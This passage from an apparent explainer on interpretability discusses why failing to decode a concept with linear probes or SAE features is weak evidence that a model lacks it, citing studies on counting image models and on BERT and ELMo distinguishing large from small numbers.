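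Failing to find a concept is especially weak evidence that the model lacks it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects strongly affected the model's answer, but linear probes had trouble reading the count from them. In the final layer, the probes could easily read the count from the object activations, but those activations had no effect on the answer. Someone who probed only the middle layers might have concluded that those layers weren't involved in counting. The choice of features can also hide a concept, as it did when SAE features often missed photographs that a linear classifier recognized. It is therefore worth trying other layers and other kinds of probe before concluding that the model lacks a concept.

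A real mismatch may also reflect the limits of the human table more than those of human concepts. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that BERT and ELMo, another early language model, distinguished large numbers from small ones where the standard human labels did not. People know this difference, and adding a column for it would remove the mismatch. If people can't think of a column that removes a mismatch, and interventions show that the model uses the distinction, that distinction is a good candidate for a concept people lack.
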